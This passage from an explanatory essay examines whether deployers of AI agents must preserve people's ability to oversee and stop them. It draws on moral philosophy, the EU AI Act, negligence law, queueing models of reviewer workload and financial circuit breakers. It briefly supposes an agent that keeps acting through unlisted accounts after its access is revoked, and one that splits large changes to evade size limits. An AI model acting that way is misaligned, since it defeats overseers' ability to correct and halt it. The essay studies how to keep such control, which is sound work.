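Henne and colleagues argue that this refutes the principle as a claim about what the words mean. If "ought" entailed "can", competent speakers who knew that Adams could not get there would deny that he ought to. One participant instead wrote, "Adams won't be ABLE to but he still OUGHT to". Henne and colleagues also deny that participants were confused, because the question gave an exact time and, in a later experiment, excluding those who thought the agent could still act did not change the results.

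It is less clear whether these people were reporting an obligation or expressing blame. Someone annoyed with Adams may agree that he "ought" to be there as a way of saying that he behaved badly, which is how Vranas interprets the abandoned bride. The correlations in the data do not settle which they were doing. In a second experiment, with an innocent breakdown, Chituc and colleagues found that "ought" judgments varied with blame but not with judgments of ability. Kurthy and colleagues reanalysed the third experiment using only participants who disagreed that the agent could act. "Ought" correlated with blame at 0.40 but also with ability at 0.32, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Cohen (2017), in *An Analysis of Recent Empirical Data on 'Ought' Implies 'Can'*, defends explanations of such results that allow the principle to be both true and intuitive.

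A 60% majority in one story is weak support for the persistence view, particularly if "ought" has the several uses that Bradley describes. The contrast between the two versions is better evidence that people do not excuse Adams for failing to go when he deliberately made himself unable to go, which both philosophical camps accept.

### The duty to preserve one's ability

Vranas's duty not to do anything that would make one miss the wedding is an example of a general duty to preserve one's ability. Haji uses an account of obligation, which he takes from Fred Feldman, that makes it possible to derive this duty. At any time, several courses of events are still open to a person, and some are better than others. Roughly, the person ought to do something if and only if they can do it and they do it in all the best courses still open. For the server company in March, the derivation runs as follows:

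1. In all the best courses of events open to the company, it reverses the damage in June.
2. It can reverse the damage only if it still has the rollback tool or an adequate substitute.
3. So in all the best courses, it keeps the tool or a substitute.
4. So in March it ought to keep the tool or a substitute.

A defender of persistence can accept every step, because in March the company can still do everything the argument requires. The company might object that the tool would have been useless because its managers would have ignored the damage anyway. On Feldman's account, this objection fails because the company's duty depends on what it could do with the tool, not what it would do. Some philosophers, known as actualists, disagree and hold that what people ought to do now depends partly on how they would in fact behave later.

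The derivation is too simple in one respect, because in March nobody knows that there will be any damage in June. The company's duty is conditional: if the agent does damage, the company must reverse it. Vranas (2018), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can Obey*, describes a wealthy father who promises his small daughter an apartment in Manhattan if she ever earns a doctorate. Twenty years later she earns it, but he has recently gambled his money away. Vranas concludes that the father has no obligation to buy the apartment now. Yet he seems to have wronged her when he gambled, although she did not yet have the degree and might never have got it. How wrong it is to destroy the means to meet a conditional duty therefore depends on how things looked at the time:

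- *Foreseeability.* The company must have been able to foresee that it might need the tool. It need not have foreseen the particular fault, only that an agent which changes records might damage some of them.
- *Likelihood of the later need.* The more probable the damage and the worse it would be, the stronger the duty. The father's gambling was worse if his daughter was close to finishing her thesis.
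- *Cost of keeping the means.* A company need not maintain every old tool forever, and it may give one up if it has another that does the job as well.

Suppose the tool costs $40,000 a year to maintain, there is a 5% chance each year that the company will need it, and customers would lose $2 million if it were needed and missing. The tool then prevents an expected loss of $100,000 a year, so deleting it is hard to defend. If the chance were 1%, the expected loss would be $20,000 and the company would have a better case. Even then, it would be saving its own money by exposing customers to the loss, so it could not treat the two sums as if it bore both.

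### Actio libera in causa

Criminal lawyers have long faced the same puzzle. German law, for example, generally requires that offenders be capable of guilt at the time of the offence. Under the doctrine of *actio libera in causa* (Latin for "an action free in its cause"), a court can still hold a man responsible for an attack if he drank himself senseless in order to commit it, because he was free when he started drinking. A companion doctrine, *omissio libera in causa*, covers failures to act and is closer to oversight. A typical example is a level-crossing keeper who gets too drunk to lower the barrier when the train comes.

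Lawyers explain the doctrine in two ways that resemble the philosophers' two views. Some treat the drinking as the beginning of the offence, which places the fault in the earlier act, as the expiry view does. Others make an exception to the rule about timing and judge the man for the later act despite his incapacity, which is closer to the persistence view. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the exception in 1996 because the criminal code does not allow for it. It also held that the doctrine does not apply to drunk driving, since a person who is drinking has not yet begun to drive. The court did not need the doctrine for negligent killing, because drinking when one could foresee driving afterwards is already careless.

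Courts elsewhere have reached similar results without using the Latin term. In *People v. Decina* (1956), New York's highest court allowed the prosecution of a driver who had killed four children during an epileptic seizure. He could not control the car during the seizure, but he knew he was prone to seizures and had chosen to drive alone.

A deployer that deletes its fallback resembles the careless driver more than the man who drinks in order to attack someone, because it rarely intends the harm. The comparison supports the condition of foreseeability, since Decina would have had a good defence if he had never had a seizure before. But it is limited because these doctrines were made for individuals who lose control of their minds or bodies, whereas a company usually loses a tool, staff or a password. Criminal law also requires a high standard of fault because it punishes people, and a company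 can have a moral duty to keep its fallback even where no court would convict it for removing it.

### How a deployer disables itself

The server company might remove its *manual fallback*, the procedure administrators used to make the changes themselves before the company had an agent. Removing it is permissible if the company has an adequate substitute, but a substitute that depends on the agent is not adequate. For example, if the agent also runs the backup system, a single fault could destroy both the records and their backups.

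Dismissing the people who knew the old procedure has a similar effect, but more slowly. The company may still have the manual but nobody who can follow it, and even those who stay lose skills they don't use. Salaries cost far more than storage, so the duty cannot require the company to employ all its former administrators indefinitely. It might keep two, or pay a few who have left to be on call for emergencies. If all the administrators resign, the company did not cause its incapacity, but it becomes responsible for it when it leaves the posts empty while the agent keeps running.

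Giving the agent access that the company cannot withdraw is the hardest case to defend. Suppose the company gives the agent an administrator's account that can create other accounts and change their passwords. When something goes wrong, the company cancels the original account, but the agent carries on through others that nobody has listed. Vranas's principle about conditional duties shows why this is worse than losing the rollback tool. He argues that people can have such a duty as long as they can make sure they do not violate it, for example by preventing the condition from arising. A company that cannot reverse damage can still obey the duty "if the agent does damage, reverse it" by switching the agent off before it does any. With irrevocable access, the company loses that option too, though it could easily have kept it by issuing an account with fewer powers.

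In all three cases, the company may also make someone else unable to intervene. Stocker describes a man who ought to pick up broken glass from a path where children go barefoot, until some of the children tie him to a tree. He can fairly complain that they kept him from his duty. The server overseer could make the same complaint if the company deleted the command she relied on. She would be excused for not intervening because she was not to blame for her inability, but the company could not use that excuse, since it chose to delete the command.

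### Accepting an impossible post

The overseer may lose that excuse if she contributed to her own inability. If she silences the alerts to watch a film, she is in the student's position. Her case is less clear if she accepts the post knowing that nobody could review the agent's changes in time. Unlike the student, she never had the ability to intervene, so she has not destroyed it.

Mizrahi (2009), in *'Ought' Does Not Imply 'Can'*, gives an example that comes close. A mother with impaired hearing takes two small children to the park. While she comforts the older one, she cannot hear the younger one crying in the stroller. Mizrahi thinks that she ought to attend to the crying child even though she cannot, and that bystanders who learned of her impairment might still think her irresponsible for taking out two children whom she could not monitor at all times. That judgment is harsh, since she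 could take both children out and keep the stroller where she can see it. If she is at fault, it is for neglecting such a precaution, not for failing to respond to a cry she could not hear.

Similarly, the overseer is not at fault for missing a change she had no time to read. She may be at fault for accepting the post if she knew, or could easily have found out, that the task was impossible, and if other people relied on her acceptance. A manager or customer who sees her name on the rota may believe that someone is checking the agent, and the company might have slowed the agent down if she had not taken the post. If she tells her employer clearly that she can review 40 changes an hour, not 600, she removes most of this fault, because the company can no longer claim that she misled it. If she says nothing, the company is still at fault along with her, because it designed the post.

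Economic pressure reduces her blame further. An overseer who would lose her home without the job can still refuse it in Vranas's sense of "can", because he counts people as able to do things that it would be unreasonable to expect of them. But the pressure can excuse her for accepting. It excuses her less if she could have spoken up at little risk, and it does not excuse her for telling customers that she checks every change. Her refusal might also achieve nothing if the company would give the post to the next applicant.

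Companies are also under economic pressure. The server company may lose business by keeping two administrators if its competitors have dismissed all of theirs. That raises the cost of preserving its ability to intervene, and a firm close to bankruptcy may have to choose a cheaper safeguard or use the agent for fewer tasks. But the pressure does not make the danger harder to foresee, and customers are no better off when every other firm has taken the same risk. Competition is a better argument for a rule that binds all the firms than for excusing any one of them, because under such a rule none would lose business by keeping the means to intervene.

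## Who the law requires to provide the capacity

The European Union's AI Act is a rule of this kind because it binds competing firms alike. It is also the most explicit legal attempt so far to divide the work of making oversight possible between providers and deployers. Its oversight duties cover only *high-risk* systems. These include AI in products, such as medical devices, that fall under the safety laws listed in Annex I, and AI for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring.

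### What the provider must make possible

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under Article 14(3), the provider can build a measure into the system before selling it, where this is technically feasible, or identify a measure for the deployer to carry out. The summary in the European Commission's *Article 14* adds that the measures should be proportional to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Article 14(4) then lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

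- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

These are capacity-securing duties, and they correspond to three of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. Understanding and interpretation fall under epistemic access, overriding and stopping fall under causal power, and awareness of automation bias falls under self-control. None of the duties corresponds to the fourth condition, fitting intentions.

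It doesn't mention time either. The server overseer can interpret the fourth change in a burst and reverse it, but she can't do both within five minutes. Because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, the better reading is that she must be able to use the listed abilities together, though a provider might argue that having each one is enough. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, points to similar reasoning in the Commission's draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. Under that draft, a high-risk system stays high-risk when a person is added to the process but cannot in fact overturn the output.

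### What the deployer must supply

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. According to the Austrian regulator RTR, providers supply the oversight tools, and deployers then assign suitable people to use them.

The server agent would probably not be high-risk as described so far. Annex III covers safety components of critical infrastructure, but lawmakers narrowed that term in 2026. They explained that a system meant solely for automation or service efficiency has no safety function, although a component can still qualify if its failure would endanger people or property. Suppose, then, that the provider sells the agent for servers that control an electricity network, where a bad change could cut off a hospital. The duties would divide roughly like this:

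| What the overseer needs | Provider (Article 14) | Deployer (Article 26) |
|---|---|---|
| To understand and monitor the agent | Explain which changes it tends to get wrong; make unflagged changes visible | Choose someone who knows these servers and train her on this agent |
| To resist automation bias | Warn of it and avoid a display that encourages automatic approval | Train her to check; keep the number of flags manageable |
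| To interpret a change | Show what it altered, with evidence she can check | Choose someone competent to judge that evidence |
| To reverse a change | Supply an undo command that restores records as well as settings | Authorise her to use it without another team's permission |
| To stop the agent | Supply a stop function that leaves the servers in a safe state | Authorise her to use it; have staff ready to take over |
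| To have enough time | Arguably, lengthen the undo period | Arguably, slow the agent or add a second overseer |

The duties about time are the least certain, because neither article sets a pace, a workload or a number of staff for a system like this one. The company might also cite Article 26(3), which preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems* shows. That freedom lets the company choose between slowing the agent and hiring a colleague for the overseer, but it would be strange to read it as letting the company do neither and still claim to have given the overseer "necessary support".

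### When these duties apply

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 as the date for Annex I systems. The lawmakers' main reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

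Many systems will be exempt for longer, because the duties will apply to systems already on the market when they begin only once their design changes significantly. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the exempt "operators" include deployers as well as providers. The exemption also applies to the model rather than the individual copy, so a provider that lawfully sells one copy in November 2027 can keep selling the same design afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption gives providers a reason not to improve oversight of old systems, since redesigning an agent to give overseers a longer undo period may bring it under the full Act, including the required conformity assessment.

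For AI in machinery, the Omnibus separates the provider's duties from the deployer's. The Commission must add requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028, that reflect the AI Act's design requirements, including Article 14. They need not reflect Article 26, which sets out the deployer's duties. A robot maker will therefore have to build a robot that people can oversee, but any duty on the factory to supply a trained overseer with authority to stop it will have to come from other law, such as workplace safety rules.

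In the meantime, little in the Act protects the server overseer. According to the law firm CMS, the Act's bans on certain practices and its AI literacy rules have applied since February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. Most remaining provisions began to apply on 2 August 2026, a date the Omnibus left unchanged (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026). Only the literacy rule, which covers all AI systems, comes close to a duty to create oversight capacity, and the Omnibus weakened it. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff were AI-literate, but now they must only take measures to support the development of AI literacy. They don't have to guarantee any individual a specific level, so the server company could run a good general course and still have an overseer who can't read the agent's logs.

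### Testing whether overseers are able

An inspector can easily confirm that a company has appointed an overseer and sent her on a course, but not that she can catch a harmful change. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, describe a choice between checklists and experiments. Checklists are simple but may reveal little about whether oversight works. Experiments can measure its effectiveness, but they take a lot of resources and their results depend on the context. It is also unclear when a company should repeat them.

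Suppose an inspector plants harmful changes among the server overseer's flags to see whether she catches them. To be 95% confident that she misses fewer than one in 100, the inspector would have to see her catch 299 in a row. At one planted change an hour, this would take more than seven working weeks, and an update to the agent in the fifth week might make the earlier results useless. To be equally confident that she misses fewer than one in 20, the inspector would have to see her catch only 59 in a row.

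According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams asked for evidence of oversight under Article 26(2) tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough. Bauer cites a randomised study that suggests even proof of training might not be enough. Forty clinicians, all presumably qualified, diagnosed torn knee ligaments from scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

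The Act's division of labour is also at its weakest on automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of the bias, although design and context help to cause it. They argue that the focus on providers does not adequately address these causes, and they ask whether the law should regulate the risk itself rather than only require awareness. In the server case, the overseer may know all about automation bias and still approve the two-hundredth harmless-looking flag unread. The company could do more by sending her fewer flags. Its duties of training and support can reasonably cover this, but Article 26(2) does not mention the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards under the Act refer to current research on automation bias, which would at least give inspectors something more definite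 to check.

### The argument from negligence

Negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, applies whether or not a system is high-risk. Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, a commentary published by the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, that current laws require the presence of oversight without putting the capacity for it into practice. This is too harsh on the AI Act, since Articles 14(4) and 26(2) are both about capacity. The criticism is fairer if it means that the Act doesn't say how much capacity is enough. Htin also warns that a regulator who requires a task that people can't reliably perform is in effect requiring a breach of duty, for which the overseer will be blamed.

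American courts often judge reasonable care by a formula that Judge Learned Hand stated in 1947. A party is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Htin argues that the formula fails when B is the overseer's effort. If a hospital buys an AI tool to detect patterns in scans that no clinician can see, the burden of checking its findings by eye approaches infinity. Under the formula, nobody is then negligent. Courts may instead infer in hindsight that someone must have been careless because harm occurred.

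Htin instead counts the burden as what it would cost the developer to build a tool that people can oversee and the deployer to design the job around human limits. This cost is finite, so the formula can be applied. Suppose harmful changes cost the server company's customers $400,000 a year and a second overseer would cost $120,000. If she would prevent half of the loss, or $200,000, the company is negligent not to hire her. If she would prevent only a quarter, or $100,000, the company is not negligent under the formula for not hiring her, though it may still have to take a cheaper measure, such as slowing the agent.

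Htin concludes from this that deployers have a duty to fit the overseer's role to human abilities and train people to handle failures, that developers have a duty to show that their systems are robust, and that both have a duty to monitor systems after release and report failures. When nobody can explain a harm, courts would presume that the developer was negligent unless it could show that it had followed a recognised standard, such as the risk-management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Europe is moving partly in this direction. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a new Product Liability Directive, which lets courts presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove.

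Such a presumption would help customers who can't reconstruct what a neural network did. But Htin's defence for developers has the same problem as the organisational chart. A developer could document every step of a risk-management process and still sell an agent whose undo command expires before anyone can use it. The defence would be better if it depended partly on evidence that overseers using the tool caught its errors.

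### Bauer's model of enforceable penalties

Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, considers whether contracts could reveal what inspectors can't see. His model concerns firms that sell AI-assisted expert work, such as audits or readings of medical scans. In the terms of the AI Act they would usually be deployers. Their clients can't tell whether anyone at the firm is able to catch the AI's mistakes. The model has four steps:

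1. *A promise to pay can show capability.* A firm promises its client a payment if the work fails. Firms with capable people fail less often, so they can afford a larger promise than firms without them, and clients can tell the two apart.
2. *The promise must exceed the loss.* Clients cannot prove every failure. If they could prove only half, a firm would have to promise twice the loss to compensate them fully on average. In general it must promise at least 1/(p(1 − s)) times the loss. Here p is the basic chance of proving a failure, and s is the proportion by which that chance falls because the people checking the work use the same underlying AI model and miss the same errors. If p is 0.85 and s is 0.4, the multiple is 1.96.
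3. *Courts may not enforce so much.* Since 2015, English courts have refused to enforce a payment for breach of contract if it is out of all proportion to the other party's legitimate interest. Bauer assumes that they would accept the upkeep of human fallback capability as such an interest, but only in cases where a promise of this sort could really distinguish capable firms.
4. *Expectations about courts help to decide what courts do.* A promise can distinguish firms only if clients expect courts to enforce a high enough multiple, m. If F(m) is the share of cases in which m is high enough, the average multiple that English courts enforce is 1 + 3F(m), because they allow four times the loss in those cases and only the loss itself in the rest.

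In the last step, expectations settle at one of two stable levels. They rise to four if they start above 1.77 and fall to one if they start below it. If people expect courts to enforce twice the loss, the promise works in 46% of cases and the average becomes 1 + 3 × 0.46, or 2.38. That is more than people expected, so expectations rise. If people expect 1.5, the promise works in about 1% of cases and the average is 1.03, so expectations fall. Once they have fallen to one, no firm can prove its capability in this way.

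Insurance matters because a promise is worthless if the firm can't pay. Insurers introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. If such exclusions leave firms able to pay less than 1.77 times the loss, courts no longer see a useful promise to protect, and expectations start to fall. In one of Bauer's simulations, firms can pay only 1.5 times the loss, and in the third period expectations fall too far for restored insurance to bring them back. They recover if the exclusion lasts only one period.

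These results depend on three assumptions. First, firms write the largest promise the law could allow, and courts enforce it either in full or only up to the actual loss. Second, courts protect the interest only where the promise would work at the multiple people currently expect. Third, cases differ in how easily clients can prove failure, though proof is never certain. The results depend especially on all-or-nothing enforcement. Bauer shows that if courts instead enforced accepted promises only at the expected multiple, the dividing line would disappear and expectations anywhere within the range of cases would fall to one.

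Bauer has verified the core of the mathematics with the proof checker Lean, so the remaining doubts are about the law. He knows of no court that has accepted the upkeep of human capability as a legitimate interest. The figure of four times the loss comes from a single line of English cases about default interest, and other plausible inputs move the dividing line to between about 1.6 and 2.2. Bauer reads the US rules on agreed damages as allowing nothing above compensation, so the high outcome does not exist there. Firms might also avoid the problem by drafting the payment as part of the bargain instead of as a penalty for breach, so Bauer treats the cost of rewording contracts as an upper limit on the harm. The model therefore supports the modest conclusion that a contract can reward working oversight without anyone testing the overseer, provided that the firm can pay and a court will make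 it pay.

### California's proposal for critical infrastructure

California considered a stricter rule in Senate Bill 833, by Senator Jerry McNerney. The bill, whose text is in CalMatters' *SB 833*, would cover state agencies that use AI to run or control access to critical infrastructure, such as dams, energy and emergency services. A person would have to monitor the system in real time and approve every plan or action before the system carried it out. If prior approval would be "substantially disruptive", the agency could review the system's actions periodically instead.

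The main rule would require an agency using the server agent to do fifteen hours of review for every hour the agent runs. The exception would let each change take effect before anyone had reviewed it. The bill would not require the agency to slow the agent down, which is the obvious way to make prior approval possible.

It would also put much of the burden on the overseers. The agency would have to designate at least one employee, who would receive annual training. But under the latest text, the "oversight personnel" themselves must set up the oversight mechanism and assess it each year. Rooksby's objection to meta-task responsibility applies here too, since these employees may control neither the agency's budget nor the agent's pace.

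The bill has not become law. The California Senate passed it by 36 votes to 0, but according to GovBuddy's *SB 833*, the Assembly's Appropriations Committee placed it on its suspense file, a holding list for costly bills, in August 2025 and held it in committee on 13 August 2026. Bills do not carry over from one two-year session to the next, so supporters would have to introduce it again. An analysis for the California Legislature suggests why cost was an obstacle. The state fire agency, CAL FIRE, said it already used human oversight for its AI tools but could not estimate the cost. The analysis put the agency's possible costs at hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, depending on staffing.

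## Speed limits on automated action

A speed limit adjusts an AI system's pace to the people who watch it. California's bill did not include one. The limit has to give the overseer time to notice an action, judge it and act on her judgement before the *intervention window* closes. This window is the time between an action and the moment when nobody can prevent or undo its harm anymore. For the server overseer, it is the five-minute undo period. Since a review takes her 90 seconds on average, a flag can wait about three and a half minutes before she starts on it.

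### How often a review finishes too late

A simple model from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the chance that she misses the window. Let λ be the average number of flags that arrive per hour, μ the number she can review per hour and t the window in hours.

1. Over a long period, the queue grows from n flags to n + 1 as often as it shrinks from n + 1 to n. A queue of n + 1 flags is therefore ρ times as likely as a queue of n, where ρ = λ/μ is the share of her time that reviews take up.
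2. A new flag has to wait for all the flags ahead of it and then for its own review. Because each extra flag in the queue is less likely by the same factor ρ, every review that ends has the same chance, 1 − ρ, of being the new flag's own.
3. She finishes reviews at a rate of μ an hour while she has work, so the new flag's own review ends at a constant rate of μ(1 − ρ), which equals μ − λ.
4. If something happens at a constant rate r, the chance that it has not happened by time t is exp(−rt). The chance that a review finishes too late is therefore P = exp(−(μ − λ)t).

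In the server case, μ is 40, λ is 30 and t is 5/60, so P is about 43%. The overseer misses the window for almost half the flags even though she has 15 spare minutes in every hour. Slowing the agent to 400 changes an hour reduces λ to 20 and P to about 19%.

| Changes per hour | Flags per hour | Average time from flag to finished review | Reviews that finish too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 30 | 6 minutes | 43% (13 an hour) |
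| 400 | 20 | 3 minutes | 19% (about 4 an hour) |
| 80 | 4 | 1 minute 40 seconds | 5% (one every five hours) |

Slowing the agent by a third removes about 70% of the late reviews. Reducing late reviews to 5% would require slowing it by nearly 90%, which would leave the overseer with nothing to review for 54 minutes of each hour and bring back the problem of wandering attention. It would probably be better for the company to combine a moderate speed limit with a second overseer or a longer undo period.

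The model assumes that flags arrive independently at a steady average rate, that one overseer reviews them in order without breaks, and that undoing a change takes no time. It also assumes many short reviews and a few very long ones. If every review took exactly 90 seconds, the late share would fall to about 23% at 600 changes an hour and under 4% at 400. Assuming that flags are independent, however, understates lateness, because one faulty routine can set off a dozen flags together. The percentages are rough, but in both versions slowing the agent reduces the late share by a much larger proportion than it reduces the agent's pace. Neither version covers unflagged changes, and at 400 changes an hour, 380 would still go through unreviewed.

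### What to limit

A limit on rate is the most direct kind, but the period over which the company measures it matters. An agent allowed 400 changes an hour could make them all in the first minute, and the overseer would need half an hour to review the resulting 20 flags. A limit of seven changes a minute allows nearly the same total without the burst.

A rate limit does not stop a single command from deleting a million records, so the company also needs a limit on the size of actions, such as the number of records a change may affect or the money an agent may spend. An agent can get around a size limit by splitting a large change into many small ones, unless the limit also applies to the running total.

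A third kind of limit restricts how many agents work at once. Three copies of the server agent could each stay within a limit of 400 changes an hour but together send the overseer 60 flags an hour. She can review only 40 an hour, so her queue would grow for as long as they ran.

The company could also impose a *compulsory delay* before a change takes effect. Unlike an approval requirement, a delay lets the change go ahead if nobody objects. It gives the overseer more time for each flag without reducing the agent's total output. But it doesn't reduce her workload, so it cannot help if flags arrive faster than she can review them.

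AI companies limit how many requests a customer may send to their models per minute, and software for building agents often lets a deployer cap the steps or spending in one run. These limits mainly protect computing capacity and budgets. An agent that made 600 changes an hour, with one request each, would send only ten requests a minute, which a per-minute limit could easily allow. The deployer therefore has to set a separate limit based on the overseer's capacity.

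### The flash crash and Knight Capital

Financial regulators had to deal with machines that act too fast for people to follow before AI regulators did. On 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company used an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the US regulators' report, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, the program was designed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes as prices fell rapidly.

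A selling pace tied to trading volume rises when others trade more, so it restrains a seller least during a panic. The pace also wasn't adjusted for how much the market could absorb. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the traders who normally buy from sellers and resell within the day never held more than 6,000 contracts combined.

At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trades in the contract for five seconds, during which traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. Prices then stabilised, and by 3:08 they were almost back to their earlier level. But the pause covered only that contract. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 other securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Five seconds is also too short for most people to work out what is wrong, so the pause's success is little evidence that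 human oversight works. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported that an advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after a major news event.

Two years later, the brokerage firm Knight Capital had people watching but no automatic limit that could stop its orders. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how a technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, leaving an old trading function in place. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, customers' orders activated that function, which kept sending new orders because engineers had moved the part that counted completed trades. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

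Senior staff saw the unwanted shares piling up when the market opened. Their monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account that held the shares had a limit of $2 million, but nobody had connected the limit to the system that sent orders. At that morning's average pace, the account would have passed this limit in about a second. Knight's engineers tried to fix the fault while trading continued, but made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that worked. They had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

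More attentive staff might have prevented the disaster before the market opened that morning, when 97 automated emails mentioned the error. Once the market opened, they could hardly have reacted within a second. If an automatic limit had stopped the system from sending more orders, they would have had time to look for the fault without the losses growing.

### What the market rules require

The US market-access rule, adopted in November 2010, already made such a limit compulsory for brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires a broker's controls to reject orders that would take it or a customer over a pre-set credit or capital threshold. The controls must also reject orders that are too large, badly priced or apparently duplicated, whether individually or over a short period. The broker must keep these financial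 controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so it cannot contract out of them as a provider of AI might try to do. Its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

Five months before the losses, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate stating only that the firm had "processes" to comply. The firm's reviewers had mostly listed the existing controls and checked that they worked as intended, without asking what would happen if the order system failed. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, according to NYU Law, without admitting or denying most of the findings. Weak controls persist despite the rule. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, from the brokerage industry's self-regulator, reports firms with unreasonable thresholds and firms that rely on a vendor's controls without understanding them. A deployer that simply accepts its AI agent's default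 limits would repeat the mistake of relying on a vendor's controls without understanding them.

Other rules slow the whole market instead of one firm. In June 2010 the SEC approved a pilot programme of five-minute halts in individual stocks. A price move of 10% within five minutes would trigger a halt, CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported. "Limit up-limit down" bands later replaced these halts, first as a pilot and permanently from 2019. The LULD Plan website explains that trades must stay within a band around the stock's average price over the previous five minutes. For stocks above $3, the band is usually 5% either way for large companies and 10% for others. If the average is $25, a large company's shares can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. When the best price on offer reaches the edge of the band and traders don't execute or cancel the orders there within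 15 seconds, the exchange pauses trading for five minutes.

Unlike the older halts, the bands let trading continue through a brief swing. The SEC economists Moise and Flaherty (2017) compared the two systems in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events* and found no reduction in clearly erroneous trades, measured by cancelled trades. Pauses became rarer for large stocks and more common for smaller ones. Because the study compared two kinds of limit, it doesn't show whether bands are better than no limit. It does suggest that a more refined limit may not reduce errors further and can interrupt some activities more often.

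### Rushing to beat the limit

A limit can also change behaviour before anyone reaches it. Trading halts across the whole US market when the S&P 500 falls by 7%, 13% or 20%. The first two halts last 15 minutes and the third closes the market for the day, according to the exam-preparation site CertFuel. Investors who expect a halt may sell early because they can't sell during it. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov and colleagues model this "magnet effect". In their model, which their data support, trading surges and prices swing more as they approach the threshold, which makes a halt more likely.

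Evidence from China is similar. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts of 4 and 7 January 2016 failed to stabilise the market and added to volatility. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* found that Chinese index futures were more likely to fall when a halt was imminent. But *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (2018) examined 3,271 brief interruptions on two European trading venues and found no such effect, with trading gradually slowing as prices neared the threshold.

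The most likely explanation for the difference is that a short pause in one stock does an investor little harm, while a long halt of the whole market leaves no way to sell. If so, a brief pause for review should give an AI agent, or the staff who depend on it, less reason to rush than a daily quota that stops all work until morning. People may also exploit a limit. *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2017) found that large investors pushed stocks up to their daily maximum and sold at a profit the next day. None of these studies tested AI agents, but a deployer could look for similar behaviour by comparing an agent's actions just below a limit with its actions far from it.

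### A waiting period between AI models

Speed limits can also apply to the development of AI. Developers now use AI models to help build better models, which is called recursive self-improvement. If each generation speeds up work on the next, the people responsible for safety have less and less time to study each one. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow down so that risk prevention can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a legal speed limit. A company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

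Anthropic has adopted a compulsory 14-day delay on using a new model, as an experiment. Safety and security work is exempt (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*), so staff can use the model to look for problems during the wait. Anthropic has also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

Forecasters expect these measures to cause modest delays. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, reach similar results for superintelligence, estimating a delay of 126 days from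 a 60-day wait and 37 days from a 14-day wait. Research would slow only a little because it would continue with the previous model, which is almost as good. The two estimates are not independent, since both use modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

Lifland also assumes the wait applies to every small improvement, but Amodei's wording covers only "significantly greater capabilities". A company might therefore avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements, much as an agent can split a large change into small ones. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

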